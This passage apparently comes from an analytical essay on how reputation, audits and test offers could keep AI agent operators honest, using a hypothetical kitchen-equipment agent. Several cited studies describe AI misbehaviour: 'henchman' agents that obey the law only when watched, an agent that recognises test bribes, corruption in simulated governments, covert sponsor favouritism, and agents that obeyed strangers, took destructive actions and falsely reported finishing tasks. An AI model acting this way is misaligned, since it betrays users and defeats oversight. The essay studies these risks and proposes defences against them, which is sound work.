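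| Addressee | The operator, plus the agent that took the deposit | The operator can't escape by replacing the agent |
| Deadline | June 30 | Nobody counts the order as ignored too early |
| Compliance | Paid in full on June 24, confirmed by the restaurant | A partial or late payment is visible |
| Appeal | None | Others can tell an appeal from a refusal |

Compliance with such an order is much easier to verify than general good conduct. Restaurants may disagree about whether the agent inspected an oven carefully, but the court has already settled the facts of the case, and the order states who must be paid, how much, and by when. The operator also can't hide an unpaid order with fake reviews, as it could a single bad rating. Compliance with orders about future conduct is harder to verify. If a court told the agent to inspect equipment properly from now on, someone would have to keep checking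 its inspections.

An operator could still fake a record of obedience. It could set up a false customer, have that customer bring a claim before a cheap online arbitrator, and promptly pay the award to itself. Paid orders are therefore good evidence only if the court or arbitrator checks who the parties are.

Even a genuine record of perfect compliance doesn't prove that an operator is honest. Suppose the operator wrongly keeps $2,000 deposits from 100 restaurants. If ten of them sue and it refunds all ten as ordered, it has obeyed every order and still has $180,000 that belongs to its customers. According to Milgrom and colleagues, a merchant at the Champagne fairs who had cheated was still in good standing if he had paid any judgments against him. Restaurants should look at how many orders an operator has received relative to its volume of trade, as well as how many it has obeyed.

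### Who must obey when the agent holds the money

The refund order names the operator, but the agent may control the deposit. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) observes that modern law ultimately directs its commands at human beings, even when it regulates corporations. The operator therefore has to get the agent to pay.

If the agent refuses because its instructions forbid refunds without the supplier's consent, the register should still list the operator as the debtor, because the operator can change the instructions or pay from other funds. The same should apply if the operator can't reach the money because it has given the agent sole control of the account. Otherwise, operators would have a reason to lock themselves out. With an algorithmic corporation, the company would own the money and owe the debt.

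The operator may also not know that its agent has ignored an order. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well for agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret. Court orders are among the easier things to monitor, since the operator usually has days or weeks to check that a single payment has gone out. But the operator has to know about the order. If the court sends it only to the agent's inbox, the agent should forward it to a named person, and the register should show when that person received it.

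### Agents designed to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and give agents legal duties without giving them rights. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so. A law-following agent would refuse an instruction to keep the $2,000 after the court's deadline. Human agents can already refuse such instructions, because the law doesn't oblige them to carry out unlawful ones.

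The alternative is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when doing so benefits the person it works for. It resembles a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attention from the police. An agent that pays the refund only to protect its operator's record is a henchman, and would keep the money if it expected nobody to find out. Reputation therefore can't replace a design that makes the agent treat obeying the law as an end in itself.

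The market may favour AI henchmen, meaning agents that will break the law for their principals. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to a principal who would like to ignore that limit. A public record of whether agents obey court orders can offset some of this disadvantage by bringing more business to operators whose agents do.

An agent's record can also show whether its design works. Current training methods can't guarantee that an agent will follow the law, even when its developer wants it to. If an agent ignored one order in ten at random, it would have only a 12% chance of obeying 20 in a row. But a henchman that knew restaurants were watching could also obey 20 orders, so the record would distinguish it from a law-following agent only if the agent believed that some of the orders would stay confidential.

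An agent's record adds less incentive to obey when ordinary courts can easily seize the operator's money. It helps most when the operator is abroad or the sum is too small to justify legal action. In some settings neither the courts nor a record works. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI prison warden that tricks the medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine. The prisoner could have sued a human warden but can't sue the AI, and in their example the state is immune too. A bad record wouldn't help either, because the prisoner can't move to another prison.

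For this reason, they make their strongest case for law-following design in government. They don't expect agents to obey every law perfectly and would let them take some legal risks. Refusing to pay a clear and final court order should rarely be one of those risks.

### Escrow instead of a court order

The restaurant might not have needed a court if its $2,000 had been in escrow. Under *ERC-8183*, a draft standard by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), a smart contract holds the client's payment until an evaluator approves or rejects the work. If the job expires without a decision, anyone can trigger the refund. When the oven failed to arrive, the restaurant could have recovered its money without the operator's cooperation.

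The restaurant would have had no such protection if the evaluator had wrongly approved the job. The standard provides no arbitration or appeal, and Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes. The client can also act as the evaluator, so a dishonest restaurant could receive good work and then reject it to get a refund.

Another problem is that the sample code published with the standard can pay the evaluator a percentage of the job's price, but only if the evaluator approves the work. At a rate of 1%, the evaluator would earn $20 for approving the $2,000 job and nothing for rejecting it. A flat fee for either decision would remove this bias toward approval.

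In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8183*, one developer describes a system in which evaluators put up a stake they can lose for bad decisions. The system would assign evaluators partly at random so clients couldn't pick a friendly one. Someone would still have to decide which evaluations were bad, which is a form of arbitration.

The standard leaves room for arbitration, because the evaluator can itself be a smart contract. Such a contract could announce a provisional decision and wait a week for an appeal before moving any money. The appeal would have to finish before the job expired. Nothing in the standard can block a refund after that, so a client with a weak case could otherwise get the money back by delaying the appeal.

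Crapis and colleagues recommend using ERC-8004 to add job outcomes to providers' reputations. Those entries would be some evidence of the quality of the work, but very little evidence of obedience to courts. A refund from escrow doesn't need the operator's agreement, so it doesn't show whether the operator would have obeyed an order. And once the contract has paid the provider, a court that finds the evaluator was wrong has to rely on the operator to return the money.

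### Conflicting, forged and unlawful orders

Sometimes an operator can't obey one court without disobeying another. A court in the restaurant's country might order the refund while a court in the operator's country freezes the same money because a supplier claims it. The operator could ask both courts to let a neutral party hold the $2,000 until the courts resolve the conflict. The register should show both orders. The restaurant and the operator could avoid many such conflicts by agreeing on one court or arbitrator before they trade.

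An agent that readily obeys courts is also a tempting target for forged orders. A fraudster could email the kitchen agent a convincing order to send every deposit it holds to an "official" account. The agent should confirm the order with the court before paying, using contact details from a source other than the email. A day's delay does little harm when the real deadline is weeks away, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. The register also needs to verify orders, or a rival could ruin the agent's record by filing false ones.

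A genuine order can also exceed the court's powers, for instance by demanding the private records of every restaurant the agent has served. The agent should normally alert its operator, who can consult a lawyer and ask the court to suspend the order before the deadline. If agents could ignore any order they considered unlawful, an operator that didn't want to pay would always find an excuse. O'Keefe and colleagues note that soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and in rare cases an agent might likewise have to refuse if obeying would cause serious and irreversible harm.

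### Telling an appeal from a refusal

Suppose two operators each receive ten orders to pay and pay seven by the deadline. One ignores the other three. The second appeals against them, and the court suspends those orders while it decides. The operator wins two of the appeals, loses the third and then pays. A score that counts only payments by the original deadline would give both operators 70%, although the second obeyed every order that remained in force. It would also push operators to pay wrongful claims to protect their records.

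But if an appeal always protected an operator's record, dishonest operators would appeal against every order. At the discount factor of 0.98 a month used for the kitchen agent, delaying a $2,000 payment for a year is worth about $430 to the operator, so it would gain from even a hopeless appeal that cost less.

According to Bernstein, a diamond dealer who appealed an arbitration decision had to pay three times the original arbitration fee and deposit cash or security for the full judgment. A register could similarly mark an order as "under appeal" only if the court had suspended it and the operator had deposited the $2,000. An operator that sincerely expected to win could usually afford the deposit, and one that appealed only to delay payment would lose the use of the money in the meantime. If the operator lost, the restaurant could collect the deposit at once. Courts may need to waive the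 deposit for small operators that can't raise the money, and the register should then record the waiver.

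## Refusing bribes

When an operator ignores a court order, the winner of the case has good reason to complain, but both parties to a bribe want to keep it secret. If a supplier pays the kitchen agent's operator $300, the restaurant may never learn that a rival's oven was better or $400 cheaper.

### Bribes, commissions and deception

A bribe is a payment or favour to an agent or its operator in return for betraying a duty to the person the agent acts for. The kitchen agent's duty is to choose the equipment that suits the restaurant best.

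A disclosed commission differs from a bribe because the customer can allow for it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) mentions Daydream, an AI shopping service that takes a 20% commission. A restaurant that knew its agent earned 20% from some suppliers and nothing from others could get a second quote or use another agent. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the operator would still earn more by recommending some suppliers than others.

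The betrayal can also come from the agent's instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer the same product, and the agent buys from the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has secretly told it to prefer that seller. The user gets a phonograph within budget, so nothing looks wrong. If the seller paid the company for this preference, the payment was a bribe, even if the language model had no information about it.

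A seller can also win an order by deceiving the agent. *TourMart* (2026) measures how far sales messages sway an AI traveller. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages caused large, predictable shifts in what shopping agents chose. A deceived agent may still be trying to serve the restaurant, so concern for its own reputation won't make it refuse. The operator has to make the agent harder to fool. *Loyal Agents* (2026) tests whether agents stick to the user's constraints and authorised evidence when outside content is manipulative.

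### The largest bribe that reputation can deter

The payoff condition for theft assumed that customers would always find out. For a bribe, the loss of future business has to be multiplied by the detection probability, p. A self-interested operator refuses a bribe of size b if

b < p × δ(V − W)

δ(V − W) is again the discounted value of the future business lost if a bribe is discovered, which is $4,900 for the kitchen agent. If one bribe in ten is discovered, the expected loss is $490, so the operator refuses a bribe of $300 but takes one of $500. If only one in a hundred is discovered, the operator takes any bribe above $49.

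These limits apply to a single offer. An operator can lose its reputation only once, so each further bribe adds less risk than the one before. Suppose suppliers offer $300 on each of 12 orders in the same month, and any discovery comes at the end of the month. Taking all 12 bribes earns $3,600. The chance that at least one is discovered is 72%, so the expected loss is about $3,516, and the operator would accept all 12 together even though it would refuse any one of them alone.

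An operator that has already been caught and has started again under a new name is even easier to bribe. If it could regain the same trade under another new name, it loses nothing by being caught again and will take a bribe of any size.

### Paying a premium for honesty

A market can deter larger bribes by making detection more likely or by making a good record more valuable. Becker and Stigler (1974) explored the second approach for police and other officials in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. *Corruption Dynamics the Golden Goose Effect* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) explains that this means paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they lose the premium if their employer catches and dismisses them.

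Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, gives the condition. An official who earns w, and could earn v elsewhere, refuses any bribe smaller than

p ÷ (1 − p) × (w − v)

With a premium of $4,900 and a detection probability of 10%, the limit is $544. It is higher than $490, which is 10% of the premium, because officials who are caught also lose the bribe. A platform could get the same effect by making the kitchen agent's operator hand over any bribe the agent is caught taking.

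The premium has to be much larger when detection is rare. Deterring a $300 bribe takes a premium of $2,700 if one bribe in ten is detected, and $29,700 if one in a hundred is. Becker and Stigler suggested recovering this cost by charging officials an entry fee for the job, which they would earn back by staying honest. But according to Olken, high entry fees would encourage the employer to fire people without cause. A platform that charged operators a large entry fee could likewise profit by expelling them on weak evidence and selling their places again.

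Some evidence suggests that a premium and detection work together. Olken describes a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospitals in Buenos Aires during a crackdown on corruption in 1996. The prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15% at first. When monitoring eased, prices rose again but stayed about 10% below their original level. Hospitals that paid their purchasing officers better saved more, but this difference was clear only after monitoring eased. One explanation is that pay matters little when detection is nearly certain or nearly impossible, and most in between.

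The future income that officials want to protect may be corrupt. Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied an Indian employment programme in which officials put made-up workers on the payroll. When cheating on one type of project became more profitable, officials stole less from another type, which suggests they were protecting their chance to steal later. The kitchen agent's operator might also refuse $300 to protect an income from larger bribes.

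### What credit-rating agencies show about paid advice

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but since the early 1970s borrowers have paid for them. When critics blamed lax ratings for the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies replied that being lax would be too dangerous because their reputations were at stake.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled this defence in *Rating the raters*. As Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain in *Credit Rating Industry*, investors don't know whether an agency is committed to the truth or will give whatever rating is most profitable. The agency earns a fee only for a high rating, because projects with low ratings don't go ahead. A better reputation for truthfulness lets it charge more for a high rating.

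Mathis and colleagues find that reputation keeps a profit-seeking rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. Other income helps because the agency would lose it in a scandal and couldn't increase it by inflating ratings.

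The same reasoning applies to the kitchen agent's operator. Suppose the operator also earns $200 a month from a bookkeeping agent under the same name, and a bribery scandal would cost it half of that trade too. The loss from discovery doubles to $9,800, and the largest bribe that reputation deters rises from $490 to $980.

Now suppose there is no bookkeeping business, and half of the operator's $200 a month comes from one supplier's disclosed commissions. If that supplier would leave unless the agent favoured its ovens, refusing would cost the operator future commissions worth $4,900 today. That is ten times the expected cost of favouring the supplier, so the supplier doesn't need to offer a bribe.

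Mathis and colleagues found that the share of subprime mortgage securities with the top rating rose over eight years, as their model predicts. But honest error could also have produced the increase. Jeon and Lovo note that in 2007 one agency's model assumed house prices would keep rising.

An intermediary can also have different reputations with different groups. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Frenkel in which borrowers know the quality of their own projects, so they can tell when an agency is lax, while investors can't. The agency builds a reputation for laxity among borrowers, which attracts their business, and keeps a clean public reputation. Suppliers could likewise learn long before restaurants did that the kitchen agent overrates bad ovens. The agent's reputation among suppliers would then reward its operator for taking bribes.

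There is evidence that credit rating agencies respond to the people who pay them. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker studied what happened after a procedural mistake shut Standard & Poor's out of much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities. Apparently because of the damage to its reputation, the agency eased its standards compared with other raters, and it partly recovered its business.

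Jeon and Lovo discuss having rating agencies charge fees in advance, whatever the rating, and having a central board assign agencies to borrowers. Restaurants could use the first idea by paying the kitchen agent a flat fee and barring commissions. The fee would have to be high enough to deter bribes. Jeon and Lovo cite work by Strausz suggesting that competition can make raters easier to bribe by lowering their fees.

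### How language models respond to offers

Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, tested how nine current models responded to an offer made to the person they worked for. Each model helped a human auditor by estimating an account balance from documents. Someone then disputed the estimate without new evidence. In some trials, the client's finance chief added that the company would be hiring next year and that the auditor would have a good chance if the audit went well. In others, the finance chief added an irrelevant remark about moving offices.

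The models referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials after the hint of a job, compared with 40 of 742 after the remark about offices. The models differed more from one another when the auditor's boss hinted at a promotion. The three GPT-6 models referred 72% of these cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 referred none. Across both kinds of offer, the models changed their estimates as asked in 52 of 1,484 trials, compared with 194 of 1,484 when the added remark was irrelevant.

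Wang points out that the accounting profession's code treats a client's job offer as a threat to independence, but largely leaves accountants to decide how to respond to a boss's hint. The results are consistent with the idea that models apply explicit rules reliably but differ where the rules leave room for judgment. A written rule against supplier payments might therefore make the kitchen agent's response more predictable.

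The models in Wang's experiment had no reputation at stake, so their training may already lead them to resist obvious inducements. But the offers were mild, each trial contained only one, and none promised anything to the agent. Wang also warns that this resistance is worth little if a simple instruction can remove it, and the operator can give the kitchen agent any instruction.

S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, found much more misconduct in simulated governments. Agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court, each with its own goals and powers. The researchers used three templates, which they don't intend as portraits of real countries:

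- The "communist" template had 21 institutions, a concentrated executive and central planning.
- The "socialist" template had 23 institutions, including an elected parliament and a constitutional court, and a mixed economy.
- The "federal" template had 28 institutions, with separate branches of government and an audit office.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 28,112 segments of the transcripts for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm. The table shows the share of runs in which at least one segment passed the researchers' thresholds for core corruption, which includes bribery, theft, extortion and favouritism.

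| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

To check the judge, the researchers had people rate 200 segments. The raters agreed with 82% of the judge's findings of corruption, and the judge caught 74% of the segments they considered corrupt.

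S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that were corrupt almost everywhere. Their evidence for this is weak, because each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 runs. For GPT-5 mini, the 95% confidence interval is 35% to 97% under the communist template and 7% to 65% under the socialist one. A single bad segment was enough to count a run as corrupt, so longer transcripts also had more chances to be counted as corrupt.

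The table doesn't show how often agents took bribes, since it combines eight kinds of corruption. The researchers wrote a short charter that banned bribes and required agents to disclose conflicts of interest, but they don't report a comparison that isolates its effect. The agents had no public reputation to lose, so the study doesn't show whether one would have restrained them. It is still a good reason to test agents before giving them authority.

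### Making bribes easier to detect

A platform could require operators to declare every payment from a supplier. Any undeclared payment would then be a breach, so a restaurant wouldn't have to prove that the money had changed the agent's recommendation.

Restaurants can also ask to see the alternatives. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models that could recommend a sponsored option. The ten open models recommended it 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user asked for a comparison. For the two older OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero. A dishonest operator could still tell its agent to leave the best rival out of the comparison, so the restaurant should sometimes check prices elsewhere.

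An agent's logs can show which suppliers it considered and why it rejected them, which is more than most human buyers write down. But *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how an assistant can favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. Suppose the kitchen agent asks how quickly an oven must heat up, because the sponsor's oven heats quickly, and never asks about running costs. The restaurant answers truthfully, and the recommendation follows from its answers. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to notice that the question about running costs was missing. The logs also wouldn't show a $300 payment from a supplier to the operator's private account.

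Audits can reduce corruption without eliminating it. In an experiment on Indonesian road projects, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in randomly chosen villages. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28% to 19%. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly poor paperwork, which wasn't enough to prove a crime. For deterrence, p has to be the chance that a bribe leads to a penalty, which can be much lower than the chance of an audit.

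The audits also led project leaders to hire more of their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check. In *Corruption in Developing Countries*, Olken and Pande (2012) find more generally that corruption responds to incentives, but that a policy's effect often fades as officials find other strategies. If a platform audited only payments, suppliers might instead offer the kitchen agent's operator free equipment or future contracts.

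Detection may also depend on how common bribery is. In one of Olken's examples, the detection probability equals the share of officials who are honest. If 90% of agents took bribes, a premium of $4,900 would deter only bribes below $544. If 10% did, it would deter bribes below $44,100. The same market could therefore settle into either widespread bribery or very little, and a temporary crackdown could have a lasting effect by moving it from the first state to the second.

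*Corruption Perceptions and Revealed Behavior* (Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis, 2026) cites an experiment with people by Levati and Nardi. Letting the victims of corruption communicate made citizens less likely to offer bribes, but had no significant effect on whether officials accepted them. Giving restaurants a way to complain publicly might similarly restrain suppliers more than operators.

Pancotto and D'Ecclesiis use a game in which three citizens can bribe a judge, who can accept the money and punish any of them. The 396 participants played under four conditions, which varied what citizens learned about each other's bribes and, in one case, let them sit out a round. The researchers leave the effect of these conditions on bribery to a companion study. They found that citizens' views of corruption in their country were not systematically related to the bribes they offered or to what happened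 to those bribes. Judges saw every offer, and those who took more bribes and punished more tended to think their country was more corrupt. Restaurants' general impressions of which agents are corrupt may likewise be a poor substitute for records of payments.

Rewards for reporting could turn the two parties to a bribe against each other. Suppose a platform pays $1,000 to any supplier that proves an operator took its bribe, and doesn't punish the supplier. The operator then has to worry that every supplier wants the reward. But a supplier could also send an honest operator $300 without warning and report it as a bribe, so operators would need a few days to return and report any payment they hadn't asked for.

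The agent could also report offers, as most of the models did in Wang's experiment. A supplier that approached many agents would then run a high risk of exposure. The reports would have to go to the platform or the restaurant, since an operator that wanted the money would ignore them.

### Test offers and what refusals prove

A platform can also test agents with bribes of its own. An inspector poses as a supplier, offers the kitchen agent $300 and records its response. If one offer in five is a test and one genuine bribe in ten is still detected, the overall probability of detection is 28% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). The largest bribe that reputation can deter rises from $490 to $1,372.

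An agent may have a clean record only because nobody has tried to bribe it. Test offers also help with this problem. If the agent can't tell a test from a real offer, ten refusals are strong evidence that it turns bribes down.

Refusals are much weaker evidence of honesty if the agent recognises tests, as GPT-5.5 appeared to do in the example from Højmark and colleagues. Suppose a restaurant owner thinks an agent is equally likely to be honest, refusing all bribes, or corrupt, taking every bribe it believes is real. A corrupt agent that recognises 90% of tests has about a 35% chance of passing ten. Ten refusals should raise the owner's confidence that the agent is honest from 50% to only about 74%.

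Fifty refusals would raise it to more than 99%, but only if each test had an independent chance of fooling the agent. If every test came from a newly registered supplier, an agent that had learned to spot new suppliers would pass all fifty. Inspectors should work through established suppliers, place real orders and pay real money.

Another kind of test measures changes in the agent's choices, so it can detect favouritism even if the agent never openly accepts an offer. In *TourMart*, an AI traveller considered the same holiday packages twice, once with a message from a seller that knew it earned a commission and once with a plain description. With one model, Qwen, the seller's message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points.

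An inspector could adapt this method by giving the kitchen agent the same order with and without a supplier's offer. If the agent chose that supplier for 50% of orders without the offer and 65% with it, the offer would probably explain the difference, provided there were enough orders. The inspector should pick the supplier at random from those that aren't the best choice. *CAVEAT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use platforms with conflicting interests, chooses its favoured products this way so that any loss to the user can't be attributed to the quality of those products.

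A record of test offers should list the size of each offer, its date and the agent's configuration at the time. An agent that refused $300 might take $3,000, and one that refused last month might have different instructions now. Testing the agent also doesn't show what its operator would do. A supplier could pay the operator, who could then tell the agent to prefer that supplier's ovens, and the agent could still truthfully report that it had never accepted a bribe. Inspectors therefore need to make offers to operators as well.

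## Refusing threats and improper requests

An operator can lose its good reputation after an act of bribery. A reputation for refusing threats can deter them beforehand, because a supplier that expects the kitchen agent to refuse has little reason to threaten it.

Reputation systems also make new threats possible. The supplier whose fridges failed inspection can threaten to post dozens of bad reviews only because reviews affect the operator's trade. The more trade a good record brings in, the more the operator can lose to false reviews, and the more it might pay to avoid them. A platform can help by deleting reviews from suppliers that made threats, but the operator may lose business while the platform investigates.

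### The chain-store game

The standard model of this kind of deterrence involves a chain of shops with a branch in each of many towns. In one town after another, a local rival sees what happened in the earlier towns and decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that costs both of them money.

Threats against the kitchen agent can have the same structure. Suppose a series of suppliers each get one chance to threaten it. Giving in costs the operator $200, while refusing costs it $300 because the supplier then posts the bad reviews. The supplier gains $100 if the agent gives in and loses $100 if the agent refuses, because the platform bans the supplier's account. A supplier will therefore make the threat only if it thinks the chance of refusal is below 50%.

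If there were only one supplier, the operator would do better to give in. Reinhard Selten pointed out a paradox in 1978 that arises when there is a long series of suppliers. It seems sensible for the agent to refuse the first few threats so that later suppliers don't try. But if everyone knows the payoffs and the number of suppliers, the agent will give in to the last one, because there is nobody left to deter. Refusing the second-to-last supplier therefore can't deter the last, so the agent will give in to that one too, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning removes the incentive to be honest in a market with a known closing date.

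Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out an odd consequence of this argument in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Even if the agent had refused every threat so far, the next supplier would expect it to give in, because everyone is already certain what the agent will do and its past conduct can't change their minds.

### Why a small doubt is enough

The paradox disappears if suppliers are slightly unsure what kind of agent they face, as Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. Suppose suppliers think there is a 10% chance that the agent always refuses and a 90% chance that it does whatever earns its operator the most. Game theorists call these two possibilities types. Milgrom and Roberts define a player's reputation as the beliefs about its unknown characteristics that others use to predict its behaviour. Here, the agent's reputation is the probability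 suppliers assign to it being the type that always refuses.

A profit-seeking agent can now gain by refusing, because refusal makes it look like the other type. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, a supplier makes no threat if the agent's reputation is above (½)^n, where n is the number of suppliers left, including that one. With four suppliers left, the threshold is about 6%, so if the agent's reputation is 10%, only the last three suppliers might make a threat. Even a reputation of one in a thousand deters every supplier until fewer than ten are left.

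The third-last supplier does make a threat. A profit-seeking agent refuses with a probability of one third, so the supplier faces a 40% chance of refusal (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓). If the agent refuses, its reputation rises from 10% to 25% (0.1 ÷ 0.4). If it gives in, everyone learns that it is profit-seeking, and both remaining suppliers threaten it.

Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result by letting rivals suspect that the chain follows a simple rule. That assumption suits AI agents, since an operator can write "never waive an inspection under threat" into an agent's instructions. Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more when the player is more patient and will face more challengers. In the kitchen example, refusing costs an extra $100 now and can save $200 in every later period, so refusing can pay over a long series at any discount factor above one third.

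An agent that gives in once may find it hard to recover its reputation. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) describes how a player with a bad reputation may rationally decide not to improve, because others are too unlikely to find out, even though the same player would have worked hard to keep a good reputation. If the kitchen agent's operator fixes the instructions that made it give in, the operator therefore also needs a way to show suppliers that the agent has changed.

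Those who make threats can have reputations too. When one supplier can threaten the same agent repeatedly, and each side is unsure how tough the other is, Kreps and Wilson find that the result resembles a price war. Each side holds out, hoping the other will give up, even if both are almost certain to lose money in the short run.

### How often others will test an agent that always refuses

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, show that a patient player is guaranteed to do almost as well as if it could commit in advance to its best fixed course of action. Their result doesn't depend on the details of the chain-store game. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a short proof, which also shows there is a limit to how often others will test an agent that always refuses.

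Suppose suppliers start with a 1% belief that the agent always refuses, and make threats only while they think a refusal is no more than 50% likely. The type that always refuses was certain to refuse, so each refusal at least doubles the probability that suppliers give to that type. After six refusals, it has risen from 1% to at least 64%. A seventh would take it to 128%, which is impossible. The agent will therefore face at most six threats. In general, the limit is

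ln(starting belief) ÷ ln(highest chance of refusal at which others still try)

rounded down. Here it is ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.5), or 6.6. A starting belief of 0.1% would raise the limit only to nine.

A profit-seeking agent can get the same protection by refusing every time. Suppose one supplier has a chance to threaten the agent each month, and the monthly discount factor is 0.98. In the worst case, the supplier makes six threats in the first six months. Refusing them all would cost the agent about $1,710 in today's money, compared with $10,000 for giving in every month forever.

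The result assumes that each supplier cares only about its own immediate gain, sees every earlier threat and response, and starts out believing there is at least some chance that the agent always refuses. It also assumes that the agent's type never changes, which rules out an operator swapping its configuration.

Fudenberg and Levine add that the result needs modifying when the players move in turn, because different plans can then look identical to observers. In a month without threats, for example, observers learn nothing about how the agent would have responded to one. This does no harm here, because the operator wants months without threats. It is a much bigger problem when customers stay away, because the agent then has no chance to prove itself.

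### Why a reputation for refusal can fade

Suppose suppliers can't see whether the agent waived an inspection, only whether the fridge later broke down. Inspected fridges break down 10% of the time and uninspected ones 20% of the time. If suppliers are 50% sure that the agent always inspects, and otherwise think it never does, one breakdown lowers their confidence to 33%. If they are 99% sure, it lowers their confidence only to 98%. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore give in occasionally with almost no damage to that reputation.

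Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that such a reputation can't last forever. A profit-seeking agent that refuses only to protect its reputation eventually starts making small concessions. Each has little effect on what others believe, but together they reveal that the agent is profit-seeking. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns the agent's total payoff as seen from the start. A patient agent can profit from its reputation for a long time before losing it.

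A reputation can last if others see each decision directly, because a single concession then shows them that the agent will give in. For the kitchen agent, that means publishing every waived inspection, so that suppliers and restaurants don't have to guess from breakdowns whether an inspection was waived.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations also need a continuing source of doubt about the player's type. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm's type occasionally changes without customers seeing it. Customers never become completely sure of the firm's type, so bad results always damage its reputation, and the firm can have reason to keep working hard. If the type is redrawn at random every period, this incentive disappears, because customers can't learn anything about the present firm from its past results. Occasional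 changes to an agent's configuration could therefore help sustain its reputation, though constant changes would destroy it.

### What is different about AI agents

The limit of six threats depends on suppliers losing $100 when the agent refuses, but an improper request to an AI agent may cost almost nothing to send. If an automated message costs one cent and success is worth $300, the message is worth sending unless the chance of refusal is above 99.997%. With the same starting belief of 1%, the limit rises from six attempts to about 138,000.

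People can also make threats and improper requests privately. A sender the agent refuses has no reason to tell anyone, so the next sender doesn't know about the refusal and may try too. The operator can publish refusals, but others need a way to check that they are real.

An operator may run many copies of an agent, and someone sending threats or improper requests can approach all of them before news of the first refusal spreads. If the copies shared a record, one copy's breach would count against the rest, but each copy would also benefit from the others' refusals.

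An agent that gives in to one improper request in 1,000 has a 63% chance of giving in at least once over 1,000 attempts. A request that works may then work again on every copy of the agent with the same configuration. In the chain-store game, a concession reveals only that the player is willing to give in, whereas a concession by an AI agent may also show others how to make it give in again.

Raising the cost of a failed attempt would therefore make reputation much more effective. Suppose an unknown sender must pay a $20 deposit, which it loses if the agent refuses and a reviewer agrees that the request was improper. The limit would fall from about 138,000 attempts to 71. Recording improper requests against the sender would have a similar effect, provided the sender couldn't change its name.

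### Pressure from outsiders

Some people who contact an agent have no authority over it and no business with it. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week study in February 2026 in which 20 AI researchers tested, among other things, how agents respond to such people. The six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. They had owners, email accounts and control of their own computers, but people other than their owners could also message them.

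The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. In one case, someone other than the owner asked an agent to keep a secret, then kept pressing it to delete an email. The agent eventually reset its email account and lost access to its mail. It had first asked the person making the request for confirmation, rather than its owner.

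The experiment shows that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers were trying to break the agents and their setup let untrusted people message an agent directly, against the software's own guidance. Some agents also reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so a register of refusals should rely on records of what an agent did, not on the agent's own account.

A reputation for refusing offers little protection against a stranger who loses nothing by trying and can then disappear. It is more useful against counterparties such as the fridge supplier, who expect to keep trading, have accounts to lose and may hear how the agent treated others.

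### Pressure from people who claim authority

Outsiders and counterparties can also pretend to speak for the operator. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tested how well agents follow rules under this and other kinds of pressure. The researchers drew 847 rules from privacy laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards, and built 4,128 scenarios around them. Agents worked in simulated offices with databases and files, and an auditor checked the logs for breaches.

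The table shows each model's compliance rate, which is the share of rules it kept, with serious rules counting for more. "Appeal" means an emotional or personal appeal, and "vagueness" means an unclear request.

| Model | No pressure | Authority | Urgency | Appeal | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99% | 79% | 82% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 62% | 75% | 81% | 87% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96% | 43% | 59% | 62% | 52% |
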